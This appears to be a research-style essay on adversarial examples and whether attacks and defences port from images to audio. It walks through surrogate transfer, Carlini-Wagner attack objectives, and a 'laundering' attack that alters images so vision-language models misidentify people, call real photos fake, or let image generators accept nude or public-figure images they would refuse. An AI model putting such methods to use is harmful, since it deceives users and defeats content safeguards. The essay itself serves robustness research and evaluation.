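# Do Adversarial Robustness Results Carry Over Between Images, Audio and Other Inputs? How to Make and Judge a Portability Claim

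## Adversarial examples and the three meanings of transfer

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, by a stated measure, to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. Most research has used images, but researchers have also built adversarial examples for speech, text, video, malware and financial records. Those who work on images often claim that their methods would work on these other inputs too. Such claims are hard to judge, partly because researchers use the word "transfer" to mean several different things.

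The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, labelled correctly, and searched for tiny pixel changes that would alter the label. In the examples they published, AlexNet labelled every altered photograph "ostrich", although a person could hardly tell it from the original. The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1.

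Speech recognisers, which turn audio into transcripts, can be attacked in a similar way. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) added nearly inaudible noise to recordings, and the recogniser DeepSpeech transcribed each one as a phrase they had chosen.

Both teams were solving versions of the same problem. Given a model f, an input x and a target output t, the attacker looks for the smallest change δ such that f(x + δ) = t and x + δ is still a valid image or recording. Finding the exact smallest δ is usually infeasible for a neural network, so the attacker uses the gradient of a loss, a number that falls as the model's output approaches t, to decide which way to change each input value. A *targeted generator* is a procedure that takes an input and a chosen output and returns a slightly changed input for which the model gives that output.

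### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

A targeted attack aims at one particular wrong output. An untargeted attack counts any wrong output as success. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets the two side by side in their simplest form, the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step:

- untargeted: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))
- targeted: x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, t))

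Here L is the loss, y the correct label and ε the size of the step. The untargeted version increases the loss for the correct label, and the targeted version decreases the loss for the chosen label. A step of this kind produced the field's best-known image, a panda that a classifier labels "gibbon".

How much the distinction matters depends on the output. A digit classifier that reads a 3 as an 8 has clearly failed. A speech recogniser that writes "test sentense" for "test sentence" has also failed, but Carlini and Wagner considered such errors of little use to an attacker. Untargeted attacks on speech can cause far worse errors than misspellings, so a count of wrong transcripts doesn't show how serious the errors are. The *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, means little unless the goal is stated. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image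 Classification* (2026), a review of image attacks, it is the misclassification rate.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has full access to the model's parameters and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker has no such access, but can sometimes query the model. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), also recognises grey-box attacks, in which the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters. NIST gives worst-case testing as the main reason to study white-box attacks. An *adaptive attack* is designed with full knowledge of the defence it will face.

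An attacker without full access to a model can borrow or train a second model, make an adversarial example with full access to it, and then try the example on the first model. The second model is called the *surrogate* (some papers write "substitute" or "proxy"), and the first is the *victim*.

Finally, the *perturbation budget* is the largest change the attacker may make. It is usually written as ‖x_adv − x‖ₚ ≤ ε, as in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026), where p selects the measure. With p = ∞, ε caps the change to any single pixel or audio sample, and with p = 2 it caps the Euclidean length of the whole change. The cap can vary between inputs. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) ties it to the loudness of the recording, so that the speech stays at least 27 decibels above the added noise. A success rate means little without its budget, since an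 attacker with no limit could replace the input altogether.

### Three claims under one word

*Example transfer* means that an adversarial example made on one model also fools another. This is what most papers mean by "transferability". *Method portability* means that the same procedure, refitted to a new domain, achieves its goal there without reusing the old examples. *Robustness transfer* means that a defence, or a measured level of resistance, holds in a setting other than the one where it was established. Papers use overlapping terms for these meanings. *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?* (2016), for instance, uses "adversarial portability" to mean *example transfer*.

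An attack method can work in a new setting even if the adversarial examples it produces work poorly on other models. *SoundBreak* (2026) reports attacks on models that take audio, video and text together, in which the attacker changes only the sound. The attacks succeeded up to 96% of the time, but the examples transferred poorly to models with other architectures.

Adversarial examples can also transfer between models when the method that made them does not fully carry over to another type of input. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained twelve networks on images of handwritten digits and made one-step examples against only one of them. The twelve networks as a group misclassified 87.9% of those examples, compared with 91.1% of examples made against the whole group. So one-step examples transferred well between image models. When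 Carlini and Wagner applied the one-step method to audio, using DeepSpeech, it produced untargeted examples but could not produce targeted ones.

Resistance can carry over where adversarial examples do not. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried adversarial training, which mixes adversarial examples with their correct labels into the training data. It cut a digit classifier's error rate on one-step adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Examples made on the ordinary network fooled the adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time. Most of them therefore failed to transfer, and the adversarially trained network resisted them almost as well as it resisted its own. Examples made on the adversarially trained network fooled the ordinary one 40.9% of the time. The setting is narrow, with small digit images and a one-step attack, and later attackers have had stronger tools.

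In a newer speech study, resistance failed to carry over. Many organisations take a public recogniser such as Whisper, train it further on their own recordings and keep the resulting model private. Nafez and colleagues made untargeted adversarial examples on the public models and tested them on the private ones. The average word error rate (wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the correct transcript's length) rose from 16.4% to 92.6%. Standard adversarial training, a defence first proposed for classification, brought it down to 42.8%, which is still about twice the roughly 20% error rate of the models trained this way on clean audio.

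They then trained a defence solely on examples from the public model. For a medium-sized Whisper in Polish, it cut the error under attack to 22.4%. Against attackers who knew the defence and trained their own surrogate accordingly, the error went back up to 57.6%. The training procedure worked on speech, but the protection did not hold when the attacker changed. Their full system, which adds two components, narrows the gap, with error rates of 24.2% and 44.1%.

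Example transfer in the ordinary sense requires two models that accept the same input, so an adversarial image cannot be tested on a speech recogniser. When someone writes that an attack "transfers to audio", they are almost always claiming method portability, and rates of example transfer between image classifiers are weak evidence for that claim.

### What a domain contains

Here, "domain" means a kind of input together with the systems that process it, while "modality" means only the physical form of the input (image, audio, text or video). The two are easy to confuse. For example, a paper that reports failure "on audio" has usually tested one type of speech recogniser, with one attack goal and one set of assumptions about the attacker.

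*SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attacks on voice systems, describes how a speech recogniser differs from an image classifier. The classifier generally takes raw pixels and returns one label. The recogniser first cuts the waveform into short overlapping frames and applies a fixed formula to each, usually mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCC), which engineers designed to keep what matters to the human ear. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from frame to frame, then assigns probabilities to characters. Finally, a decoder searches for a likely string of words, and that search has no gradient for the attacker to follow. To make the recogniser output a chosen sentence, the attacker has to manipulate all the frames at once.

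So at least five things change between photographs and speech: the input type, the preprocessing, the model's architecture, the structure of its output, and the threat model, meaning the attacker's goal, knowledge and means of delivery. Changing the delivery alone can change the result. Carlini and Wagner fooled DeepSpeech with recordings fed to it as files, but the same recordings failed when played through a loudspeaker.

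Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues tested several of these parts separately in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*. They built a small recogniser for the spoken numbers one to nine, trained five copies, and measured how often a targeted example made on one copy worked on the others. Then they changed one component at a time.

| Change to the recogniser | Targeted example transfer |
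|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Images of handwritten digits in place of audio | 19% |
| MFCC replaced by trainable layers | 60% |
| Recurrent network replaced by a convolutional layer | 88% |
| One label per recording in place of a character sequence | 99% |
| Larger vocabulary | 19% |
| Longer word sequences | 4% |

Replacing sound with images reduced transfer, which suggests that sound itself was not the obstacle. Removing the sequence output helped most, followed by removing the recurrent network. However, the test was unfair to images, because they were fed in as one long row of pixels and passed through an MFCC step meant for sound. The experimenters also had to use a tiny recogniser, because transfer on the full DeepSpeech stayed at 0% whatever they removed. The table is good evidence that the parts matter separately, but much weaker evidence of how much each one matters in a large recogniser.

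Transfer can also depend on how a model was trained. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (Olivier, Abdullah and Raj, 2022) found that targeted attacks transferred up to about 80% of the time between speech recognisers pretrained on unlabelled audio, but almost never to recognisers without that pretraining.

Input type can still determine by itself whether an attack method carries over. Changing a pixel's value slightly in either direction leaves a valid image, but the fields in a network traffic record must agree with one another. NIST cites two papers in which attacks from continuous domains such as images produced traffic records that could not occur. NIST also describes its taxonomy of attacks as independent of modality. Both can be true because the terms carry over more easily than the procedures. The terms can still reflect the type of input they were developed for. *Insights on Adversarial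 Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review of attacks on data in rows and columns, notes that the most common definition of an adversarial example comes from image data.

### Where the question came from

NIST traces adversarial examples against simple spam filters to 2004, before images became a target, but the claims about neural networks in general came from work on images. Szegedy and colleagues tested examples made on one digit classifier against others. Between two networks of similar design, 20.3% of the examples fooled the other network in one direction and 6.6% in the other, while larger random noise fooled neither. They concluded that adversarial examples are "somewhat universal", though every dataset in the paper consisted of images.

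Goodfellow and colleagues then gave a reason to expect this weakness to be general. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts each of n input values by ε in the direction its weight favours, and the weights have average size m, the total changes by ε·m·n. No single value changes by more than ε, however many values there are, so in a long enough input, changes too small to notice can add up to a large effect. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness, and that models trained on the same task learn similar weights, so a change that harms one tends to harm another.

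That argument doesn't depend on pixels. The paper lists LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network that speech recognisers used, among the models expected to be vulnerable. But its experiments all used image collections (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet).

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, widened the range of models and drew the broadest conclusion, that machine-learning methods are open to black-box attack "regardless of their structure". They compared deep networks, logistic regression, support vector machines, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers. A support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the examples made on logistic regression. Deep networks were much harder to fool, with rates from 0.82% to 38.27% depending on which model the examples were made on. Because every model classified the same handwritten digits, the comparison could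 show that transfer does not require a neural network, but not whether it occurs with inputs other than images.

Carlini and Wagner wrote that transferability "is believed to be a fundamental property of neural networks", and they listed measuring it on audio as future work. The failure of the one-step attack in their experiments was already evidence against the linear account as a general explanation. They attributed the failure to the MFCC calculation and the repeated passes through an LSTM, a type of network that Goodfellow and colleagues had expected to be linear enough to be vulnerable to such attacks. They called this evidence preliminary and asked other researchers to separate what is fundamental to adversarial examples from "properties which occur only on image recognition".

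They raised the same doubt about defences. As far as they knew, nobody had tested any existing defence on anything but images, and they argued that a defence meant to make neural networks robust should help in every domain. That standard is too strict for someone who only wants to protect a camera, but it is right for anyone who claims that a defence repairs a weakness of neural networks in general.

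## Stating the claim: what "it needs only targeted adversarial examples" assumes

Claims that a method is portable often rest on a short argument. A researcher develops a method on images, and one step makes targeted adversarial examples. Other domains also have targeted generators, such as the one Carlini and Wagner built for speech, which succeeded every time. The researcher concludes that the method should work in those domains too.

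Computer scientists call this kind of reasoning a reduction, because it hands the hard part of one problem to a procedure that solves another. Written out, it goes like this:

1. Method M reaches its goal in domain A by calling a targeted generator.
2. Domain B has a targeted generator.
3. So M reaches its goal in domain B.

M is a *dependent method*: it uses the generator as one component among several. The conclusion doesn't follow from the two premises as they stand. It needs four more:

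- *Reach.* The generator in B can produce the outputs that M asks for.
- *Access.* It can do so with no more access to the victim model than M assumes.
- *Observer.* Whoever sees or hears the changed input in B accepts it.
- *Counterpart.* The other steps of M have working equivalents in B.

A generator can exist and still fail any of these. For example, Carlini and Wagner's generator needs the recogniser's parameters, so a method that attacks a commercial service from outside can't use it on its own.

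### Multiplying the success rates

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a generator succeeds on the surrogate in 90% of attempts, that 40% of its examples also fool the victim, and that observers accept 80% of them. If these three events are independent, all three occur with probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.288, or about 29%, so the method fails most of the time even though each step's success rate looks tolerable.

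The events are rarely independent, and the exact formula is

P(G, T, O) = P(G) · P(T | G) · P(O | G, T),

where G is success on the surrogate, T success on the victim and O acceptance by the observer. The last factor is the acceptance rate among examples that have already fooled the victim, which few experimenters measure. If someone had measured the three rates separately over all attempts, the true joint rate could lie anywhere from 10% to 40%. It is 10% if the failures never coincide (10% + 60% + 20% of attempts lost), and 40% if every example that fools the victim also passes the other two tests.

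The perturbation budget is the most obvious source of dependence, because a larger change usually transfers better but is easier to notice. Multiplying a transfer rate from a large-budget experiment by an acceptance rate from a small-budget one is therefore a mistake. The choice of target also matters, since a target that resembles the source may be both easier to reach and harder to spot.

Repeated attempts, by contrast, raise the attacker's chance of success. If each attempt succeeds 28.8% of the time, three independent attempts would succeed at least once 64% of the time. But attempts on the same input against the same model tend to fail together, and the attacker needs some way to find out which attempt worked.

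### The image case: laundering AI authority

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) describes a dependent method whose parts are unusually easy to tell apart. It targets vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in text. The attacker alters a picture slightly so that the model gives an honest answer about a different picture. A user who trusts the model then applies that answer to the picture on the screen. In one example, a chatbot declares a poisonous mushroom safe to eat because its answer is about an edible one.

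They plan each attack as if the attacker had a *perception oracle*, an imaginary device with complete control over what the model perceives. The oracle shows the observer a source image and gives the model a separate target image. In some settings the attacker also picks the question. The planner must find a combination in which the model's honest answer about the target causes the harm. A standard generator then approximates the oracle by making the source image resemble the target to several public versions of CLIP, a family of models that match pictures with captions. The attacker submits the result to a commercial model whose parameters are unknown.

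The oracle also limits what the attacker can achieve. If a model can look up current news, no target image will make it answer "who died today?" with the name of a living person, so a better generator would not help. The attacker instead has to show the user a headline about a dead billionaire, give the model a portrait of Elon Musk, and ask "who is it?"

An attack counts as a success only if it meets two conditions. The model's response must serve the attacker's aim, and the observer must find the exchange indistinguishable from whatever reference the attacker has chosen, such as an ordinary conversation about an ordinary picture. The measured rates mostly concern the model's response:

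| What the altered image had to achieve | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Model names the chosen public figure | 22–54%, depending on the model |
| Model fails to name the real public figure | 84–96% |
| Model calls a photograph of a real historical event fake | 37.5–100% |
| Image generator accepts a nude photograph it would otherwise refuse | 70–100% |
| Image generator accepts a public figure it would otherwise refuse | 86% |

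The paper's headline success rates, 22–100% across six models, cover the identity and nudity experiments. The low end comes from attacks that had to produce one particular name. Hiding a person's identity was far easier than getting them identified as a chosen person, so the success rate for hiding identity does not apply to a method that needs a chosen one.

For the content-filter experiments, Zhang and colleagues also inspected the generated pictures, because the attack is pointless if the original subject has disappeared. In the public-figure experiment they checked a 15% sample, and some of the pictures only resembled the person. For attacks aimed at ordinary viewers, they don't report how often people notice the alteration, and they acknowledge that it can be visible in high-resolution images. They call their success rates strict lower bounds because an attacker can privately test other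 combinations until one works. That is reasonable for an attacker who can keep trying, but for a single attempt, the share that meets both conditions cannot be higher than the share that fools the model, and may be much lower.

Prominent text in the image caused the clearest failures. When the attackers altered only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, the attack failed on every model. Altering the whole screenshot worked on several models, but not when the user asked what the article said about the person. For medicine packages, the attackers had to let each colour value change by up to 32/255 of its range, compared with 8/255 for most images, and the models still often mentioned the wording on the original package. Unlike a true oracle, the generator leaves the source image in the model's input, where a model that reads well can still use it.

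Other failures were unrelated to the generator. The attack needs a model that answers the question, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4 generally declined to identify people in photographs, so the researchers left them out of the main identity experiment.

### Tests on newer models

Several teams have since tried stronger generators on newer models. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (August 2026), Jia, Qin and colleagues tested 1,000 pairs of source and target images on each of five recent commercial models. Their targeted examples succeeded 56–61% of the time on three GPT-5.6 models, 76% on Claude Opus 5 and 81% on Gemini 3.7 Flash. Two older generators succeeded only 25–32% of the time on the GPT-5.6 models. Newer models resisted some generators much better than others, so a low success rate for one generator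 is weak evidence of how another will perform.

These numbers are not directly comparable with those of Zhang and colleagues. The budget was 16/255, twice their usual one, and an attack counted as a success when another model, GPT-4o, judged the victim's captions of the altered image and the target image to be similar enough. That is a looser test than naming a particular person. The experiment also tested only the generator. Nobody asked these five models whether a real event was fake or a poisonous mushroom edible, so the results show that a key component still works on them, but not whether the full method does.

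The attacker's level of access affects the success rate, though sometimes only slightly. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) reached up to 93% on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without querying the victim model while making the example, and up to 97% when they could query it. The gap looks wider at small budgets. Zhang and colleagues found almost no targeted success at 4/255 when they attacked from outside the model. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) had full access to the victim and completely replaced the image's content in 38% of cases at the same budget. Their test was strict, requiring the model to name the target, confirm that it was present and deny that the source was. The two studies attacked different models, so the comparison is rough, but it shows why the claim that a generator exists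 at 4/255 is incomplete without the attacker's level of access.

Full access to a model doesn't guarantee that an attacker can produce targeted adversarial examples either. In white-box tests, *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports targeted success above 45% on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B at larger budgets, but only about 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision at every budget tried. If we can't assume that a generator of such examples exists for every image model, a claim about all of audio needs successful attacks on more than one recogniser.

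### What an audio version would have to show

Zhang and colleagues make no claim about audio. They expect their attack to work on any model "with a sufficiently CLIP-aligned visual representation", which is a claim about other image models. Someone could extend the argument to audio, where a user would play a clip to an assistant and ask about it, and the assistant would answer honestly about a different clip.

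Reach requires the generator to produce whatever descriptions the plan calls for. Carlini and Wagner's result on DeepSpeech doesn't settle whether it can, because a transcript is a narrower output than an answer to a question. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) comes closer. Its attack added one fixed noise pattern per target to many recordings and obtained three chosen commands from an audio language model, with average success rates of 72.8–92.6%. Random noise did not produce them. This is a start, but an attacker who wants to plan freely needs a generator tested on targets that someone else picked, preferably at random.

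Access is the weakest point at present. The closest audio counterpart to the CLIP attack is *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio* (Torp, Niyigaba and Breuer, 2026). It used four public versions of CLAP, which matches sounds with captions as CLIP matches pictures with captions, and tested the resulting examples on five systems the attack had not queried. One of them, Audio Flamingo 2, has a CLAP-type encoder trained independently of the four. Small changes to a recording made Audio Flamingo 2 choose the attacker's class in 3.3% of cases on one collection of everyday sounds and 13.1% on another. The second figure overstates the attack's success, because that collection has only ten classes and the system misclassifies at least half of the unaltered recordings, so some hits would occur by chance. When the task was to find a matching caption, the attacker's caption entered the top ten 0.6% of the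 time on one dataset and never on another.

Sharing an encoder helped, but not reliably. Torp and colleagues scored how well each system's caption matched the one the attacker wanted. Small changes raised the score from 0.22 to 0.61 for a system called EnCLAP, but only from 0.19 to 0.21 for another, ClapCap, although the attackers had used both systems' encoders as surrogates. What a system does with its encoder's output evidently matters as well. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) similarly reports that attacks carried over to commercial voice models, but that precise outputs were harder to obtain when the victim shared only its audio encoder with the surrogate.

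Torp and colleagues' attack worked much better when they generated a new recording of the same kind, such as a different gunshot, instead of altering an existing one. On Audio Flamingo 2's encoder, the generated clip entered the top ten results for a chosen text search 52% of the time, compared with 6.1% for small changes. But a listener has to accept the generated clip only as a gunshot, whereas an altered clip has to pass as the original recording. Generating a new clip would suit an attacker who posts their own audio, but would be useless for one who wants to discredit a famous speech. Two automated systems judged whether the new clips still belonged to the right category, and Torp and colleagues leave a study with human listeners to future work. They did not test speech systems.

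To support the observer premise, listeners would have to hear the altered clip under realistic conditions and still report the source. This is possible in principle for speech recognisers. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) hid their changes beneath louder sounds and confirmed with human listeners that the changes were effectively imperceptible, but they had full access to the recogniser. In an audio version of the laundering attack, the same clips would have to pass the listening test and fool an unseen model.

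Researchers can also carry a method over by dropping this premise. *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (2023) demonstrates one attack in both images and audio, and states that the size of the change was not bounded and that stealth was not a goal. The result shows that the models tested can be attacked through either input, but not that a listener would miss the attack.

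The counterpart premise requires the plan itself to make sense in sound. People must trust assistants to judge recordings, and there must be questions whose honest answer about one clip misleads a person who hears another. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the attacks on image generators worked because the part of the system that approves a request relies on the misleading representation, while the part that draws the picture still follows the visible content. If so, carrying those attacks over to audio also requires voice or music editors to divide the work the same way, and they may not. The failures on printed text also suggest testing whether the attack survives when someone in the recording says aloud what the listener is hearing. Speech is full of such information, so testing an audio version only on barking dogs and sirens would miss a likely difficulty.

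### How published generality claims have fared

Published versions of the argument tend to be brief and hedged. An early one appears in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (2018), on attacks that make a trained network perform a task of the attacker's choosing. Its experiments made image classifiers classify handwritten digits with shuffled pixels, which look nothing like ordinary images. The paper concludes from this that "reprogramming across domains is likely", and leaves audio, video and text to future research. The inference is weaker than it sounds, because the shuffled digits still entered an image classifier as pixels. The experiment varied the attacker's task but not the type of model attacked.

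Later work partly confirmed the prediction. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks* (2018) reprogrammed text classifiers, including recurrent ones, using a new version of the method designed for discrete words. *Cross-modal Adversarial Reprogramming* (2021) crossed domains in a different way, encoding sequences of words or other symbols as images for an image classifier. Both results support the general idea, but they don't show that the original procedure would work on a speech recogniser.

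*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) makes a similar claim about an attack that evades defences designed to detect suspiciously similar queries. After success on images and a preliminary trial on text, the paper describes the approach as "likely relevant for other domains" and leaves raising the success rate and changing fewer words to future work. The wording is reasonable for what was tried, but the observer premise remains open for text, because an attack that changes too many words is easy to notice.

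Clean-label poisoning tests the reduction more directly, because one of its steps is generating targeted adversarial examples. The attacker alters some of the training data but leaves the labels correct, so that the trained model misbehaves whenever its input contains a trigger. Researchers first developed the attack for image classifiers. *Clean Label Attacks against SLU Systems* (Li Xinyuan, Joshi and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to a model that extracts commands from speech, using a short car horn as the trigger to turn "activate" into "deactivate".

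With 5% of the eligible recordings poisoned at random, the attack succeeded 21% of the time, and with 10% it succeeded 97% of the time. Multiplying per-example success rates would not have predicted this jump, because the victim model learns from all the poisoned recordings together. Li Xinyuan and colleagues call transfer from the attacker's model to the victim a "crucial assumption". Their setup made it easy to satisfy, because the attacker knew the victim's architecture and training recipe and lacked only the random seed. When they poisoned recordings that were already difficult for the attacker's model, the attack reached 99.3% success with just 1.5% poisoned. But below about 2.5%, success rates varied from less than 25% to nearly 100%, which they attribute to chance differences in training that affect transfer, so a single high result in that range is weak evidence that the attack is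 reliable.

Another poisoning attack, *VenoMave* (2020), had already worked against speech recognisers, with success rates of 86.67% on spoken digits and 80% on a larger set of spoken commands. It altered less than 0.2% of the training audio on average. Listeners still transcribed more than 85% of the poisoned samples as their original labels, and the paper notes that evaluations of clean-label poisoning on images lacked such a check. The speech work therefore gave better evidence for the observer premise than the image work had.

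Cloaking uses the same component for protection. An artist or speaker alters their work slightly so that a generative model cannot imitate it properly. Here the reduction has failed even between two uses of images. *Glaze* (2023), which presents a tool that protects artistic style, refitted Fawkes, an earlier tool that protects faces from recognition. The refitted Fawkes had the same feature extractor as Glaze and the same limit on visible change, but it still offered only limited protection against imitation. The problem must therefore lie in the rest of the method, possibly in the choice of target. The refitted Fawkes aimed at a random artwork by another artist, much as the original aims at another person's face.

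Cloaking can work for voices. *VoiceCloak* (2025) reports defence success rates of over 71% and 63% on two speech datasets, where random noise gave very limited protection. But its method was designed around the weaknesses of one kind of voice-cloning model, so its success gives little support to the claim that an image cloak refitted for audio would also work.

### When the modular argument is sound

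Engineers often reason this way. A program that calls a sorting routine doesn't need a new proof of correctness when the routine is replaced by another that meets the same specification. Similarly, if a dependent method's performance depends only on stated properties of the generator, and a generator in the new domain has those properties, the method will work there. Running a new experiment for every combination would then be wasteful.

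The laundering attack shows the appeal of this claim. Its plans refer to an oracle rather than a particular algorithm, so a stronger generator can replace a weaker one without a new plan. The attack's limits also carry over, because if no honest answer about a target clip would mislead the listener, no audio generator of this kind will help. The attacker can learn this without altering any audio.

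"Makes targeted adversarial examples" is a very incomplete specification because it omits the targets, whose model is attacked, the budget and the observer. *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (2021) aims to build a method for many domains, but acknowledges that some components, including constraints, "still need to be crafted from prior knowledge". How much the domains differ also matters. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) advises researchers who propose a general defence to consider at least one domain other than images. It recommends audio as the easy comparison, because images and audio are both large and mostly continuous inputs, and warns that language is much different.

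Even a detailed specification can fail if the generator only approximates it. The oracle hides the source image from the model, whereas a real generator leaves traces of it. Grok recommended worn-out shoes that the attackers had altered to resemble Air Jordans, but mentioned "Air Jordan styling", which could alert an attentive buyer. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar saw models combine contradictory signals from the source and target into one coherent story. A plan that assumes the model sees only the target may therefore fail.

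A testable claim about audio laundering might have two parts. The first is that a generator with access only to public CLAP models makes an unseen assistant describe the target in at least half of all attempts, and the second is that listeners who hear the same clips still describe the source. The claim would cover short recordings of everyday sounds, with targets drawn at random from a published list. Torp and colleagues have measured some of the first part, and for small changes to existing recordings, the results on an independently trained encoder fall far short of the claim. None of these studies has measured both parts together.

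## Building a targeted attack in a new domain

Adapting an image method to another kind of input usually requires building a new targeted generator. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* gives two reasons why researchers treat images as the standard case: anyone can see whether two pictures look alike, and image data and image classifiers have a simpler structure than audio or graphs. An image attack may rely on either property, and the parts that do will need replacing.

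### The objective for images

Carlini and Wagner's speech attack grew out of one they had built for images. A classifier's label can't guide the search for δ, because it stays the same under most small changes and then switches abruptly. So Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, replaced the requirement that the classifier output the chosen label t with a function f that is zero or negative exactly when it does, and minimised

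‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

Here ‖δ‖ keeps the change small, f pulls the output towards t, and the constant c sets the balance between them. The attack fails if c is too small, because the image barely changes, and succeeds with a bigger change than it needs if c is too large. On handwritten digits, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, so it searched for the smallest value that worked.

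They also compared seven versions of f. The best produced changes about a third the size of those from the worst, which was cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers and the one earlier papers had most often suggested. Its gradient is tiny near the original image and grows steeply further away, so a c large enough to get the search moving soon becomes far too large. One of the best versions was

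f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , 0 )

where Z(x′)ᵢ is the classifier's raw score for label i. This f measures how far the target trails its strongest rival. It reaches zero as soon as the target takes the lead, and from then on only the size of the change matters.

The result must also be a valid image, with whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255. Carlini and Wagner searched over continuous values and then rounded them. When rounding broke an attack, they repaired it by adjusting one pixel at a time. Their attack produced the target label for every image they tried from three datasets. On ImageNet, they could produce any label they wanted by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel.

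Porting the attack to another domain therefore requires a new f, a way to pass its gradient back to the input, and a way to keep the input valid.

### From one label to a transcript

An ImageNet classifier scores each of 1,000 labels, but a speech recogniser has no such list. DeepSpeech divides each second of audio into 50 frames and, for each frame, gives a probability to each of 28 symbols (the 26 letters, a space and a blank). One second of audio therefore has 28⁵⁰, or about 2 × 10⁷², possible symbol sequences, and the number grows exponentially with the length of the recording.

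To turn a symbol sequence into text, the recogniser merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks. With ε for the blank, "a a b ε ε b" becomes "abb". Many sequences give the same text, and each is called an *alignment* because it shows which letters go with which frames. Over three frames, the text "ab" has five alignments: aab, abb, abε, aεb and εab.

The probability of a transcript p is the sum over all its alignments, and the probability of one alignment π is the product of its frame probabilities:

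P(p | x) = Σ_π Πᵢ P(symbol πᵢ in frame i)

The connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss is −log P(p | x). Listing every alignment would take far too long for a real recording, but a standard algorithm computes the sum over alignments efficiently by reusing partial results. Engineers use this loss to train recognisers on recordings in which nobody has marked where each letter occurs. It also helps an attacker, who doesn't have to decide in advance which moment of the recording should produce which letter.

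The CTC loss is an imperfect replacement for f because it reaches zero only when the target transcript has probability 1, and the recogniser outputs the target well before that. The search may therefore keep changing the audio after the attack has succeeded. Carlini and Wagner accepted this in their first version because the result would still fool the recogniser, even if the change was larger than necessary.

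### The attack on DeepSpeech

The gradient has to pass from the CTC loss back through the recurrent network and the MFCC calculation to the audio samples, of which there are 16,000 per second. Earlier work on hidden voice commands had found it hard to optimise through this preprocessing and built its commands one frame at a time. Carlini and Wagner differentiated through the whole system and adjusted the entire recording at once.

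"Audio Adversarial Examples: Targeted Attacks on Speech-to-Text" sought to limit the loudest sample in the added perturbation, δ. This is hard to minimise directly because reducing one peak lets another grow, and the search swings back and forth between them. The attack instead minimised the squared length of δ plus c times the CTC loss, with a ceiling on loudness. Each time it succeeded, it lowered the ceiling and continued until it found no solution.

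The experiment used the first 100 test recordings from Mozilla's Common Voice collection. Each recording was given ten wrong transcripts as targets, chosen at random from those it was long enough to produce. An attack succeeded only if DeepSpeech's transcript matched the target exactly. With full access to the model, all 1,000 attacks succeeded.

The mean distortion was −31 dB, meaning that the peak of the added noise was on average 31 decibels below the peak of the original recording. The 95% interval was wide, from −15 to −45 dB. At −15 dB, the noise peaks at about 18% of the recording's peak, so a perfect success rate doesn't mean that every example was quiet. Each extra character in the target phrase added roughly 0.1 dB of distortion. Each attack took about an hour on one graphics card, or a few minutes each when ten ran together.

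A second stage made the changes quieter. Suppose the target is "ABCD" and the recogniser already outputs "ABCX". Only the last letter needs to change, but the CTC loss also falls if the A becomes more A-like, so the search makes some unnecessary changes to the A. Carlini and Wagner fixed the alignment from a successful first-stage example. Each frame then had a single target symbol, like an image with a single target label, so they could apply their image loss frame by frame. They also gave each frame its own constant c, because some characters were harder to produce than others.

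This lowered the mean distortion to −38 dB, less than half the earlier amplitude. But the new examples worked reliably only with *greedy decoding*, in which the recogniser picks the most likely symbol in each frame. Under *beam search*, which combines the probabilities of several alignments before choosing a transcript, the output was often closer to the target than to the original, but not an exact match for the target.

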